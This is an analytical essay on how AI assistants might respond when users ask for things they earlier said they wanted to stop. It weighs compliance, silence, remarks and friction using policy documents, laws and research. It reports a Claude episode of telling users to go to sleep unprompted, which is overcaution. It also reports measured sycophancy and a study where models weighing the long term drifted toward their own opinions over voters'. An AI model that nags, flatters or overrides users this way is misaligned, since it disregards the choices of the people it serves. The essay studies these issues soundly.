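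Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to fixed rules, partly because it thinks training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour more widely. A model taught always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. A rule to mention bedtime after midnight could have the same effect. But Anthropic admits that judgment is less predictable. Ines might get a remark on Tuesday and none on Thursday, without knowing why.

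The constitution also warns against encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. This guidance fits Daniel's case quite well if he has said he wants to write better and then asks the assistant to write his essay. It is less useful for the game, because he isn't using the assistant to avoid learning a skill.

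It is hard to decide when Ines has reflected, since she may see the same late night differently on Sunday, on Wednesday and years later. Appealing to her autonomy doesn't settle this either, because she made her own decision on both Sunday and Tuesday.

The company that runs the service can also limit what an assistant discusses. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude do this if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. For example, it says Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. A food delivery company could probably tell Ruth's agent not to bring up customers' diets. It would have a respectable reason, since many customers would hate such comments, but it would also sell more chicken as a result.

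OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, under the heading "No other objectives". When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the Spec, it said models should help users make their own best decisions. Models should avoid steering users with an agenda, but should also work to understand their goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. An assistant following this could ask Daniel whether he wants to start the essay first. If he says no, asking again would start to look like steering him with an agenda.

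OpenAI also announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would show gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. A reminder based on session length would miss Ines if she opened the assistant at 12:35 and asked for a video five minutes later, but it might interrupt Daniel after two hours of good work on his essay. Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model that session length is weak evidence of whether the person still wants to be there.

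### What the laws require

Legislators have concentrated on companion chatbots and social media, and the main rules differ in whom they protect.

| Where | Whom it covers | What it requires or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243, signed in 2025) | For breaks, only users the company knows are minors | A reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
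| New York's AI companion law (in force since November 2025) | Users of any age | A notice at the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that the user isn't talking to a human |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI services (December 2025), which preceded the 2026 rules | Users of any age | A reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and an easy way to leave |
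| The European Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok (February 2026) | Users of any age, with particular concern for minors and vulnerable adults | Changes to addictive features such as infinite scroll, and effective screen-time breaks, including at night |

If Ines talks to a companion chatbot until two in the morning, New York's law entitles her to be told that it isn't human, but she presumably knows that already. California's break reminder would not apply to her because she is an adult. The Chinese draft comes closer to what she needs, but it would apply only after two hours of use.

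The European case is the most relevant to her videos because it concerns the design of the feed itself. But it applies to a social media platform, and the finding is only preliminary. Ruth's shopping agent and Daniel's request for help with a game probably fall outside the two American laws, which cover chatbots that can act as companions.

None of these measures depends on what a user has said they want. That makes them easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a notice appeared after three hours without reading anyone's conversations. But a company could comply fully and still ignore every resolution its users make.

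### How models behave

The developers' documents describe intentions, so it matters how closely their models follow them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes a million conversations from March and April. Keeping one per user left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of those the user asked for personal guidance. Anthropic then used another Claude model to check whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by praising too much or giving way when challenged.

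A study of guidance conversations found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic used the patterns from the study to train newer models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Other things changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement.

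These figures don't show how Claude would treat Ines, Daniel or Ruth. Anthropic counted only conversations in which people asked what they should do, and "more like the last one" isn't that kind of question. The measure also covers only one kind of mistake, sycophancy. If an assistant reminded Ines about midnight and refused to drop the subject after she said "ignore that", a grader checking for sycophancy might approve, because the assistant held its position under pressure. Anthropic says it has begun to monitor whether Claude preserves users' autonomy, and hopes to include this in future research.

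*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests for both kinds of mistake. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately. The study covered 20 models and six behaviours that should support agency, two of which are relevant to disavowed habits. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 requests and another marked the answers.

One was to ask a clarifying question when a request lacked crucial information. The average score was 12.8%, and 12 of the 20 models scored below 10%. If current models are similar, an assistant is more likely to guess what Ines meant on Sunday than to ask her.

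The tests also measured respect for unusual values. A user might care about palindromic numbers, for instance, and have to choose between satisfying that preference and getting more money. A model lost marks if it steered the user towards the money. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but were the worst at this, averaging 23.3% against 56.2% for Meta's. That should worry Ruth if she has decided that her Wednesday chicken is worth it, because a model might press conventional benefits such as health on her.

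None of the tests involves a user whose own statements conflict, and the models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, are no longer the newest. The scoring is also debatable. The language model's scores agreed moderately with the average of 468 human raters, but the raters agreed much less with one another, so people don't share a clear idea of what supporting agency looks like.

### When a model weighs the long term itself

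An assistant might try to avoid these difficulties by estimating what would be best for the user over time. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests a political version of this idea. A delegate votes as the people they represent would vote, while a trustee votes for what they judge to be in those people's interests.

Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be, from 0 to 100, under a yes and under a no. In one version, it did this for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the estimates:

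*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + … + *α*⁵*u*₅

Here *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the future more weight. Suppose a model scores "yes" at 40 for the first period and 60 for each of the other five, and scores "no" at 70 for the first period and 50 for each of the others. If *α* is 0, only the first period counts and "no" wins 70 to 40. If *α* is 1, "yes" wins 340 to 320, but the result then depends on the model's guesses about the next 25 years, whereas the voter knows a lot about the first period.

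The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy. When the models gave more weight to the long term, their votes on policies that divide experts, such as immigration and the minimum wage, moved closer to their own views.

| Model | Agreement with its own view as a delegate | As a trustee weighing the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
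| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The shift was largest for the voters whose views differed most from the models'. Among Republican profiles, agreement rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while among Democratic ones it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Where experts largely agree, weighing the long term usually moved votes towards their position. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models already agreed with the experts on those policies, so they would have produced the same pattern by simply voting their own opinions.

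The voters were fictional, so nobody can ask them whether the trustee served them better. No one has shown that the same thing happens with bedtimes and takeaways, but it seems likely. A model that favors a midnight bedtime would probably treat sleep as being in Ines's long-term interest, and the users it overrode most often would be those who have thought about it and disagree.

Developers can also write the response they prefer into a test's scoring. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect bad habits that ordinary testing misses, so they trained models to have some, including recommending immediate gratification. On their scale, where lower is better, a response scores 0 for clearly recommending the long-term option, 50 for presenting both sides without a recommendation, and 100 for enthusiastically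 recommending the short-term option.

This works because they stipulate that the long-term option is clearly better. That is reasonable for training a model with an obvious flaw, but even their example is less clear. A man 47 days sober has to choose between his morning treatment programme and two weeks of freelance work that could help rebuild his career. The approved answer is to ask for later meetings and otherwise turn the work down. That may be good advice, but rebuilding his career is also a long-term goal.

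If the scheme were used as a general standard, it would penalise an assistant for staying neutral about Ruth's dinner. It would treat eating the chicken as a mistake before anyone had asked how much she enjoys it, how often she has it or where her guilt comes from.

### Training for what happens later

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training models on immediate approval rewards answers that please people now and misses effects that build up through repeated use. They review evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and identity. In one year-long study, cancer specialists who used AI were more productive at first but gradually lost expertise.

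They argue that written principles don't fully solve this, because training with them still usually evaluates one answer at a time. The assistant's answers on each of Ines's late nights could pass such a check even though a winter of those nights could be bad for her.

They also warn against the solution tried by social media companies, which moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term value. The companies mostly measured that value by whether people kept coming back, so Ines's nightly visits would count as a success.

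Much of the evidence Denton and colleagues cite concerns people who rely on AI for work or company, so it applies only loosely to videos and takeaways. They accept that a person's later well-being is hard to trace to a particular model's behaviour, because so much else affects it. They also recognise that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, and they don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of the good life.

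Anderson and colleagues propose something more specific with their opt-in well-being mode. They suggest three sources of training signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

- features of a single answer that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty;
- a second model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out;
- comparisons between whole conversations, based on what users say days or weeks later.

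Potential-based shaping can turn the second model's predictions into a reward for each turn. Leaving aside a discount for delay, the reward is the prediction after the turn minus the prediction before it. Suppose the predicted chance that Ines will be glad on Wednesday is 0.4 when she asks for a video, 0.6 after the assistant mentions the time and 0.7 after she replies. The rewards are 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.3. A longer conversation that ended at 0.7 would earn the same total, so the assistant would gain nothing by prolonging it.

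As Anderson and colleagues note, shaping doesn't help developers choose the right goal. If they rewarded an assistant when Ines was asleep by midnight instead of when she was glad on Wednesday, shaping would only make it learn the wrong goal faster. This is one reason to prefer the third source, Ines's follow-up answers. They come from her, whereas a model's predictions could repeat the drift that Fulay and colleagues found.

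They answer four objections to the well-being mode. One is that most people want an assistant that does what they ask and would find a well-being assistant intrusive. They reply that the ordinary mode would remain the default. That protects Ruth from intrusion if she never opts in, but the well-being mode then does nothing for people who never find it.

Another objection is that follow-ups are unreliable and invade privacy. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, and want companies to collect as little data as possible and only with permission. They point out that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits this. But they want the mode to notice patterns such as lost sleep or growing dependence, and the assistant can't do that for Ines without keeping some record of her nights.

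They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that the mode is opt-in and that users can override it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want those audited too. A good first thing to audit would be a "coach" button that appeared just after Ruth mentioned her weight.

The last objection is that developers could leave the training alone and change only the product. Anderson and colleagues think a model trained for immediate approval would keep undermining such changes. This is plausible for conversations, where such a model might talk Daniel out of his own deadline. It is less convincing for Ines's videos, since a six-second pause reduced teenagers' social media use without anyone retraining a model.

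Since users could also switch modes whenever they liked, Ines could go back to the ordinary assistant at 12:40 and ask again.

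## Choosing between compliance, silence, a remark and friction

When Ines asks for another video at 12:40, her assistant has to respond within seconds with little information about her, so its developer has to decide in advance how it should choose. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable users, criticizes developers' tendency to frame such choices as safety versus autonomy and leave the options in between largely unspecified.

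When the user hasn't asked for a lock, the assistant can choose from four responses, ordered here from lightest to heaviest: compliance, silence, a remark and friction. Compliance and silence differ in what the assistant adds unprompted.

- **Compliance:** the assistant treats the request like any other. It may also suggest three more videos, or fries with the chicken.
- **Silence:** the assistant does what the user asked and doesn't mention the disavowal, but it adds nothing that feeds the habit. It doesn't line up the next video or tell Ruth that she deserves a treat, a line that Kane and colleagues count as a mark of bad advice.

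### The procedure

1. **Is there a live disavowal?** The user must have said it themselves, about this habit, and recently enough that they would probably say it again. A guess based on their viewing history doesn't count. If there is no live disavowal, comply.
2. **Is this request a lapse?** If the user has a reason that the disavowal didn't allow for, such as a cancelled shift, or if they wanted only to cut down and this falls within their limit, comply.
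3. **Could the disavowal be the mistake?** If the habit gives the user something they need, or the resolution came from one bad mood, stay silent now and ask about the resolution another day.
4. **Are there signs of compulsion?** If several have lasted for months, mention the pattern and offer help, even if the user has never disavowed the habit.
5. **Has the user asked for help with this habit?** If so, give the help they asked for, on the terms they agreed to.
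6. **What is the lightest response that fits?** Start from silence. Choose a remark or friction only if it is likely to do enough good to justify its cost.

Most requests need only the first question and a quick check for signs of compulsion, because most people have never told their assistant they want to stop doing what they are asking for.

The best time to settle the fifth question is when the user disavows the habit. On Sunday, Ines's assistant could reply, "Would you like me to do anything about that, or were you just saying?" She can answer in a few seconds, while she isn't tempted, and either answer saves the assistant from guessing on Tuesday.

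### An expected-value test for friction

Friction helps some people and gets in the way of others, and the assistant usually can't tell which it is dealing with. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a principle for regulators in this position, which they called asymmetric paternalism. It favours measures that do a lot for people who are making a mistake and cost everyone else very little. For an assistant, the same idea gives a simple test. Friction is worth adding when

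*P* × *e* × *b* > *c* + (1 − *P*) × *f* × *m*

- *P* is the chance that this request is a lapse.
- *e* is the chance that friction stops a lapse, and *b* is what the user gains if it does.
- *f* is the chance that friction stops a choice the user endorses, and *m* is what they lose if it does.
- *c* is the annoyance, which the user bears in either case.

Suppose *e* is 0.36, *b* is 5, *c* is 0.5, *f* is 0.1 and *m* is 4. Friction is then worth adding when 1.8*P* is more than 0.5 + 0.4(1 − *P*), or when *P* is above about 0.41. All these values are illustrative. The 0.36 comes from users of the app one sec, who had installed the friction themselves, so it is probably too high for someone who hasn't asked for any.

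The threshold rises quickly under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Friction pays when *P* is above |
|---|---|
| The values above | 0.41 |
| There is an even chance that the right theory of welfare puts *b* at 0 | 0.69 |
| Friction stops only half as many lapses (*e* = 0.18) | 0.69 |
| Both of these changes | Never |

Both changes are plausible. The theories of welfare had conflicting implications for Ruth's dinner, and people who haven't chosen friction may well ignore it more often. With both changes, adding friction would do more harm than good even if the assistant were certain that the user's choice was a lapse.

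*P* is also hard to know. In Zheng and Choe's study, even an assistant that could tell which sessions would last more than five minutes would have found possible lapses in only about 29% of them (14.9 ÷ 51.4). That is well below 0.41, although the participants wanted to use their phones less. A recent and specific disavowal should raise *P*, but nobody has measured by how much.

Friction that passes the test may still be worse than a remark. Suppose a remark stops 10% of lapses and 2% of endorsed choices, and causes only 0.1 in annoyance. With *b* and *m* at 5 and 4, a remark beats silence when *P* is above 0.31, and friction beats a remark when *P* is above 0.44. A remark is best only in the narrow range between them, and a small change in any of these guesses would move that range. Zheng and Choe recommend something similar for phones, borrowing the medical principle of the lowest effective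 dose. They suggest that an intervention should get stronger as the gap between what people intend and what they do widens, and that users should be able to adjust the settings.

Friction that is worth its cost must still pass the four tests for a fair nudge.

### Ines at 12:40

Suppose first that Ines hasn't asked for help. Her remark on Sunday was specific and is only two days old, but she may have a reason to be up, so her assistant might put *P* at 0.5. Friction passes the test with the original values but fails if either *b* or *e* is halved. Since she hasn't chosen the friction, *e* should be lower than 0.36, so her assistant shouldn't add any.

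Whether to make a remark is harder to decide. The assistant could write, "Here's another one like it. It's 12:40, by the way." That is enough if she has lost track of time, and she can watch the video without responding to it. A developer who was less sure that stopping would do her good could reasonably choose silence. If she then asks for another video, the assistant should play it without mentioning the time again.

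*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people give up their own judgment to AI systems, lists some replies that hand a decision back to the user. One is to ask how a choice fits with the user's stated values. That would be a heavy question to ask about a comedy clip at 12:40, but it suits Wednesday afternoon, when the assistant could ask, "You said on Sunday that you'd like to be off your phone by midnight. Shall I help with that, or leave it to you?"

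If Ines had already answered "yes, slow me down a bit", friction would be easier to justify. She would be more like the users of one sec, so 0.36 would be a fairer guess, and she would probably resent the pause less. If *c* fell from 0.5 to 0.2, friction would be worth using whenever *P* was above 0.27. At 12:40 the assistant could write, "Here's the ten-second pause you asked for. Play now, or stop for tonight?"

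### Daniel and the essay

Daniel's essay is due at noon tomorrow and he has barely started it. He has said he hates procrastinating but hasn't asked the assistant to do anything about it. If he misses the deadline, he could lose marks he can't get back, so *b* might be 20 instead of 5. Friction is then worth adding when *P* is above 0.12. Even if it would stop only one lapse in ten, it is worth adding when *P* is above about 0.38.

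The assistant can add enough friction here by asking once, "Your essay's due at noon tomorrow. Do you want to get the introduction done first, or go straight to the game?" If he picks the game, the assistant should help him with it properly and not bring up the essay again that evening. If the essay were due in three weeks, an evening's delay would do little harm, and the assistant should help with the game without asking.

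He might also answer that he is exhausted and is taking the night off. That is a plan, and the assistant should respect it. Choi and colleagues designed their screen-reading assistant to count work messages as a distraction when someone has said they mean to take a break.

Now suppose that at seven he had said, "Keep me on the essay until nine." At 8:15 he asks about the game. The assistant could reply, "You're on the essay until nine, so I'll save this for then. I'll answer now if you tell me you've finished or the plan has changed." He can get his answer with one sentence, but he has to decide to abandon the plan instead of drifting away from it.

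If he is the other Daniel, who has been playing until 4 a.m. most nights for over a year, the fourth question applies, and the assistant should offer help with more than the essay.

### Ruth's usual

Ruth has said that she wants to stop ordering fried chicken on weeknights, but nothing more about it. Her dinner already takes 40 minutes to arrive, so a further delay might stop only one lapse in 20. Even if her agent were certain that this was a lapse, friction would be worth only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to her, less than the 0.5 she would lose through annoyance. It is also doubtful that stopping would benefit her at all. A remark could make her feel guiltier without changing what she orders.

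So her agent should place the order and write, "Ordered. It should be with you at about ten past seven." It shouldn't mention weeknights or offer her a larger portion at half price.

The answer changes if Ruth has told her agent, "Before you order chicken on a weeknight, show me something I could cook." The agent could then write, "Your usual is £11.50 and takes 40 minutes. Egg fried rice takes 15, and you bought eggs on Monday. Which would you like?" If she chooses the chicken, the agent orders it without comment, because it has already shown her the alternative she asked for.

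### The case for always complying

*SIGMA* (2026), which concerns training models from a written specification, includes a principle that makes a good case for compliance. Under this principle, users are intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them and have to live with the consequences of their decisions. A model should point out risks they may not have considered and then respect their choice. Ines brought up the risk herself, so the principle gives the assistant little reason to mention it.

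There are other good arguments for complying. An assistant that always complies is predictable, and it doesn't need to remember which habits users have disavowed. It also gives its developer no power over users' personal habits. People who want friction can already get it from an app built for the purpose. And because the assistant is bad at recognising lapses, it will often be wrong if it acts on a guess that the user is having one.

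This position gives the right answer for Ruth and does Ines little harm on any one night. It does worse with Daniel, who might be glad of a question that takes him two seconds to answer. An assistant that always obeys the latest message also can't honour standing requests. A defender can reply that complying includes following earlier instructions that were meant to cover this moment. That seems right, but it makes the position very similar to the procedure above. The remaining dispute is whether the assistant may occasionally volunteer a sentence or a question when the stakes are high.

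### The case for friction by default

Other people think that an assistant that cares about its users should slow them down without waiting to be asked. Anderson and colleagues note that a good parent doesn't give in to every request for sweets, and that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things. They use this to argue for a mode that users can choose, but the same argument could support slowing down users who haven't chosen it. The people who most need help with procrastination may also delay asking for it. A ten-second pause is a minor inconvenience, and many of those it stops might be grateful. Compliance isn't neutral either when the videos come from a feed designed to keep people watching.

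The point about people who never get round to asking is the strongest of these. The comparison with parents is weaker, because Ines is an adult. Mentors and therapists are closer to what she might want, but people usually choose them and know what they are for.

An episode in May 2026 gives some idea of how users might react to an assistant that is caring by default. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that hundreds of people on Reddit had complained or joked that Anthropic's assistant Claude kept telling them to go to sleep. Some found this thoughtful and others annoying, particularly because Claude often got the time wrong. One user said it often happened at about 8:30 in the morning. Claude told another to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Sam McAllister of Anthropic called it a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. IBM's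 *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) quotes him as adding that it was "very useful when right" but too "coddling" at times.

Nobody designed these reminders, and posts on Reddit don't show what most users thought. The reminders were also only remarks, and a forced wait at 8:30 in the morning would have annoyed people more. But the complaints are what we would expect from a default that doesn't depend on anything the user has said.

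A default pause after midnight would sometimes help Ines, but it would also slow down colleagues who have just finished a late shift and people who can't sleep. A default based on the time or the app would miss Daniel if he asked about his game at eight in the evening, and it would hinder Ruth without helping her.

If the assistant asks by default whether users want help, it keeps much of the appeal of a caring default. Someone who would never look for a setting can still answer that question on Sunday.

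### How mistakes show themselves

An assistant can interfere too much or too little, and the signs are different.

| Sign | Likely mistake | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Too much interference | How often the assistant raises a habit again after the user has declined help |
| Users hide the habit | Too much | Whether people mention their goals less often after a remark, or start a new conversation before asking |
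| Users leave for a more compliant product | Too much | Whether they still do the same thing elsewhere |
| Users later regret what they did | Too little | What they say the next day and some months later |
| Users later regret having stopped | Too much | The same follow-up, sent to people who stopped |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. *Adaptive Capitulation* warns that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or work around them, and *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) predicts that users will replace an assistant that scolds them with one that doesn't. But if Ines stops asking for videos after midnight, she may have switched to another app or be asleep. The assistant's records look the same in both cases, so the developer has to ask her.

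Users are also much less likely to complain about too little interference than about too much. People complain about a nagging assistant right away. Someone who gets every video they ask for is usually satisfied at the time, and if they regret it later, they are unlikely to write to the company. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore gradually make the assistant more compliant.

Ratings can have the same bias, because they depend on what raters have in mind. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people who imagined wanting to reason a situation out for themselves tended to prefer a retrained model's answers to the original model's. The result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), but it suggests that developers should ask some raters which answer they would want with their longer-term goals in mind.

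Developers can also use an existing set of tests. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with what they would prefer now. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury also wants extreme workouts. A second model can argue with the assistant for ten rounds to test whether it gives way. But every scenario treats the long-term goal as the person's genuine one, so an assistant could do well by always siding with the resolution. A developer should add scenarios in which the resolution is the mistake, or in which the user has a good reason to make an exception.

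Kelley and Riedl also found that the effect of personal details depends on the model's role. Models giving advice challenged the user's assumptions more when they had a description of the user. In debates, a model gave up its position more often when the other side's arguments drew heavily on personal experience. So a developer should run the tests with and without what the assistant remembers about the user. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating such tests after every major update and checking whether some groups of users get more pushback than others.

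Finally, a developer can replace the invented values in the expected-value test with measured ones. With users' permission, the assistant could add the pause on randomly chosen nights, then ask the next day whether they were glad they had watched. Suppose the results for 1,000 requests of each kind were as follows.

| | Watched and regretted it | Watched and were content | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
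| No pause | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Pause | 300 | 540 | 160 |

If next-day regret is a fair sign of a lapse, *P* is 0.4. The pause stopped 100 of about 400 lapses, so *e* is 0.25, and 60 of about 600 endorsed choices, so *f* is 0.1. With the other values unchanged, the pause would be worthwhile only if *P* were above 0.55. Since *P* is lower than that, the developer should drop the pause or try a version that annoys people less, even though it prevented 100 late nights that people would have regretted.
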